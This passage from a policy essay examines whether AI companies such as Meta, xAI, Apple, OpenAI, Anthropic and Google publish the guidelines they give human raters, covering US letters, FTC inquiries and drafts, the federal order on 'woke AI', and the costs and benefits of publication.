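Anyone outside Meta or xAI would need the full text of the rules to run that experiment, but only parts have come out. American officials have demanded more since August 2025, and some companies have published long statements of how their models should behave.

### Letters and orders

Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta the day after the Reuters story, asking for its Content Risk Standards, "evaluator guidelines", refusal policies, red-team reports and any papers on these risks prepared for senior leaders. He also asked for documents showing who had decided to revise the standards, when and why. The evaluator guidelines could have been the most revealing item, because they might have shown how contractors chose between two answers that the standards called acceptable.

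Senator Edward Markey also asked for the standards by 29 September. He wanted to know how Meta used the document in developing its chatbots, and whether the people who tried to break the chatbots had access to it. The published excerpts are not enough to answer either question.

Until Congress issues a subpoena, a company can answer letters like these as selectively as it likes. When Markey wrote to Meta about chatbots and young people in 2023, the company confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations but, by his account, ignored his question about whether it had studied the effects on them. Neither of the 2025 letters appears to have led to the standards being made public.

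The Federal Trade Commission (2025), which enforces American consumer protection law, has stronger powers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. They also had to describe how they generate answers, approve characters, test for harm and enforce their own rules. A full answer about testing would probably mention raters, but the commission's public list of what it requested doesn't name rater guidelines. The inquiry did not cover political slant.

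The commission does not appear to have published a report from this study. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes a Freedom of Information Act request, made in January 2026, for the commission's internal records on AI and children. The request came from a law firm that had represented the mother of a boy who died by suicide, in her case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. It could lead to the release of the staff's own assessments. The companies' manuals are less likely to be released, because the act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information.

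A newer FTC investigation covers OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission confirmed it in autumn 2026 but declined to give details, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Keith connects the investigation with increasingly autonomous AI systems and doesn't mention any demand for training guidance.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed an order on federal purchases that gave companies a financial reason to disclose more. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. If an agency ends a contract because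 the vendor won't comply, the vendor pays for removing the model.

That exception makes disclosure an alternative to neutrality. Taken literally, it would let a developer keep a rule like xAI's "hard yes" as long as users could easily learn of it. Vendors can show their ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or "other relevant documentation". Rater guidelines would count as relevant documentation, but a vendor can disclose something else instead.

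In December 2025, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies what to ask for when buying language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set a minimum for every purchase and suggested further items for agencies that want more assurance.

| What the agency asks for | When | What it could reveal about rater guidelines |
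|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Nothing, since it covers what users may do |
| Model, system or data cards | Always | At most a summary of the training |
| User guides and a way to report biased answers | Always | Nothing |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Optional | Possibly the rules on truthfulness |
| System prompt | Optional | Nothing directly, though it may contain similar rules |
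| Results and methods of bias tests | Optional | How the vendor defines bias when it grades answers |
| Any training done outside the United States | Optional | That raters work abroad, but not what they are told |
| Changes made by a reseller, such as fine-tuning | Optional | That another firm has added rules of its own |

A company can therefore satisfy the minimum without handing over any of its rater guidelines. An agency could request them under the item on training steps. But Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and a vendor would probably say that its guidelines qualify. He also did not tell agencies to publish what they receive, so even a full disclosure might stay within the contracting office. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance on to its buyers in May.

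The order also gives the government influence over the kind of rules that leaked. Trump named critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that distort AI, and he named none from the right. Vought's version of the neutrality principle is more even-handed because it drops the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but a company hoping for a federal contract will have read both documents. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported the concern that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots, and compared the order with China's state-driven approach.

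The easiest way for a company to comply quietly is to edit its rater manual, because the manual is confidential and customers couldn't detect the change. Apple removed its manual's mention of systemic racism in March 2025, four months before Trump signed the order, so the order can't explain that edit. But the edit does show that a company might have to delete only two words.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (2026) proposed a policy statement that would reach beyond federal contracts. Under the draft, a company that distorts its chatbot's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving consumers. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that "steering" could include avoiding controversial topics or trying to limit legal exposure. Meta's refusal to tell teenagers where to get an abortion might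 count under that definition, as might a rule that made Apple's assistant evasive about Tim Cook.

A company could protect itself with a disclosure, but the commission wants one prominent enough to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer". Few companies would put such a notice on a product, and most would be more likely to change the rule or stop writing such rules down.

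Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression, urged the commission to withdraw the draft. They accept that the government may often choose what kind of AI it buys, but object to extending the same preferences to everyone else. They point out that the commission gives correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'" as its examples of distortion. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

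*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting*, a 2026 article by the law firm ZwillGen, makes a technical objection as well, arguing that a model has no neutral state for a developer to steer it away from. A developer that trains a model to resist a user's bias might be overriding the user or preventing an error, depending on who judges. xAI's rule against confirming a user's bias raises this problem. But even without a neutral baseline, a company that advertised a truth-seeking chatbot while telling raters to reward a known falsehood would be misleading its customers. ZwillGen proposes checking whether companies can back up their claims, which would cover that case and leave the commission out of most political arguments.

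The draft may never take effect in this form. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) considers the draft's theory fairly aggressive for an administration that wants less regulation of AI. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the commission had set no date for a final version when PYMNTS later published *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Even a final statement would not by itself create a new legal duty (PPC Land, 2026).

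### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document to create training data. That version included sample requests with better and worse answers, much as Apple's and Meta's documents did. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, beginning with faithfulness to what people intend, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment for cases the instructions don't cover.

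Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies even more on judgment. Anthropic wrote it for Claude and uses it in training. It gives reasons for most of its instructions and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information in neutral language and not volunteer opinions, but also not to invent balance where the facts don't support it.

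Under that guidance, Claude would probably answer xAI's question about racism against white people by explaining the two definitions. But a rater might have to choose between an answer that says yes and adds a sentence about the sociologists' definition, and one that spends three paragraphs on each definition. The constitution doesn't specify which is better. Apple's manual offers more guidance because it grades concision separately.

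The published documents explain a developer's reasons better than the leaked ones, which seldom do so beyond single examples. A GlobalLogic worker who knew the reason for the rule on slurs could have told a teacher's request from a prank. But a rater with fifteen minutes for a task can't weigh several pages of philosophy, so the company or its vendor still has to turn the reasons into instructions. Meta says its staff went wrong at this step.

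Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its current rater guidelines. The guides for OpenAI's Project Lily became public through 404 Media. Anthropic's constitution refers to more specific company guidelines without reproducing them all, and the political traits and grading instructions that Anthropic has released are not a rater manual. No published policy would have revealed Surge's list of websites, which Anthropic says it didn't know about.

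### Earlier manuals that companies released

OpenAI was more open about its raters in 2022, when its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included excerpts from its instructions to about 40 contractors. The company told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when testing the finished model. The reports on the later leaks contain nothing as useful. A reader needed both sets of OpenAI's instructions to see what the company was rewarding without concluding that it cared too little about truth.

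In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI released the part of its reviewer guidelines that dealt with controversial topics. Reviewers were not to favour any political group. If a user wanted an argument for burning more fossil fuels, the chatbot should write it without adding qualifications. It should not argue in its own voice for something like genocide or slavery, but it could describe the arguments other people had made.

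This extract is only a few pages long, but readers can apply it to cases OpenAI didn't mention. For instance, an essay against corporate diversity programmes is neither inflammatory nor dangerous, so ChatGPT should write it without lecturing the user. Readers who disagree with the rule can also say exactly which instruction OpenAI should change. They might think, for example, that a one-sided case for fossil fuels could mislead a user who takes it for a summary of the evidence.

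Google went further with the guidelines for its search raters. After years of leaks, it published a shortened version in 2013 and the full text, about 160 pages, in 2015. It has kept publishing updates, which now include a log of changes. Website owners can read how raters should judge a page about medicine or voting, and reporters can compare one edition with the next.

Google publishes its guidelines for search raters but keeps the ones for Gemini confidential. This may be because search raters mostly judge pages that other people wrote, so an embarrassing result reflects less on Google than an embarrassing answer from Gemini would. But Google also has more responsibility for what Gemini writes, which is a reason to want the Gemini guidelines more.

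### What publication would add

Some of the leaked rules contain faults that outsiders would have spotted quickly. An election official would have asked what happens under GlobalLogic's exemption for repeated lies when a user supplies the wrong polling date. A family doctor would have noticed that Surge's ban on medical advice conflicts with its respect for expert consensus on vaccines. Companies could hire such reviewers, but not for every subject their chatbots discuss.

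Publication would also expose quiet changes. Readers know about Apple's deletion of its definition of intolerance because Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines. If only the March version had leaked, they would not have known that there had ever been a definition. Dated public versions would also show whether an edit came before or after a president's complaint, and whether a company had softened its rules on race or vaccines while seeking a federal contract.

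General policies can't replace examples. xAI and Anthropic could both endorse truth and balance, and they would still disagree about "a hard yes". Readers need to see the marked answers to learn what each company means by those principles.

### What it would cost

Published rules could help people evade safeguards. Surge's pair of requests about breaking into an office, for example, shows which wording gets help. The danger is real for weapons, hacking and fraud, where a small change in wording may turn a refusal into useful help. Most political rules pose little such danger, because knowing that Apple treats diversity policies as controversial doesn't help anyone cause harm.

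Google's public guidelines for search raters can show how people game public rules. Consultants study them closely and sell advice on making websites look trustworthy. Google still publishes them, perhaps because the ranking system differs from the raters' manual. A chatbot's reward model also differs from its raters' manual, so an outsider who knows the rules still has to find out what the model learned from them.

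Companies have a stronger case for secrecy when a manual describes an unreleased product or lists a chatbot's weaknesses. But this information loses value quickly, and a rule about racism or abortion reveals little about engineering. Rivals would also gain less from the manual than from the labels, which take thousands of paid hours to produce.

Critics can quote a public manual unfairly, especially its red-team prompts and its examples of answers to reject. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, as the leaks show, and it makes the damage harder to repair. Meta, for example, says the worst passages in its manual were erroneous notes, but it has not released the surrounding pages that might support its account.

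I find the fear of blander rules harder to answer.

A company that expects senators and reporters to read every example may replace a precise instruction with "use good judgment", then tell raters what it really wants in a video call. The public document would then mislead outsiders. Google's search guidelines are some evidence against this, because they have stayed long and specific after more than a decade of publication. But a rule about whether Black people can be racist is more likely to bring a letter from Congress than a rule about the quality of a shopping page.

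The commission's draft policy adds to the incentive. It treats companies' marketing, such as xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", as promises to consumers. A published manual could add hundreds more such promises. Any departure from the written rules, such as Claude's on abortion in Timoneda's test, could become evidence in a case. A government that wants more disclosure should not punish companies when a model breaks its written rules despite their honest efforts.

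### Between secrecy and full publication

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest several milder requirements that might survive a challenge under American free speech law. One is publishing a model card, a short standard account of a model's training and performance. Another is publishing system prompts, which 89 per cent of participants in a 2026 study supported to some degree. A third is publishing results on agreed benchmarks, though the groups think current benchmarks are too flawed to make compulsory.

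None of these would have revealed Apple's definition of intolerance or xAI's marked examples, because none shows which answers raters had to reward.

The groups' legal reasoning could apply at least partly to rater guidelines. They argue that publishing a system prompt burdens a company less than writing a statement about its own ideology, because the prompt already exists and the company doesn't have to take a side. A rater manual already exists too, but it resembles a newspaper's internal instructions to its editors. A court might decide that forcing a company to publish it interferes with editorial judgment, a problem that voluntary publication avoids.

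Summaries are the weakest compromise, since the company chooses what to leave out. Apple could have summarised its March 2025 edits as "updated guidance on harmful and sensitive content", which would have been accurate but would not have told readers what changed. A change log is better if it gives the old and new wording. Few people would read 70 updates a year, so the log would have to be limited, perhaps to definitions of harm, rules on contested subjects and rules on children.

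An independent auditor could read the whole manual in confidence, compare it with the version the vendor passes on, and check a sample of labels against both. This would catch an unauthorised list like Surge's, or raters who ignore the rules, without revealing the manual to burglars or rivals. It would not settle whether "a hard yes" is the right answer to reward, because people disagree about that for political reasons, and an auditor whom xAI selects and pays has no special standing to decide it for them.

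The most sensible arrangement would combine these. Developers would publish their rules on politics, health and children, with examples and dated changes, and say whether each set of labels is used for training or testing. They could withhold detailed security material and delay publishing anything that reveals an unreleased product. An auditor would confirm that raters receive the same rules the public sees, including any given by video call.
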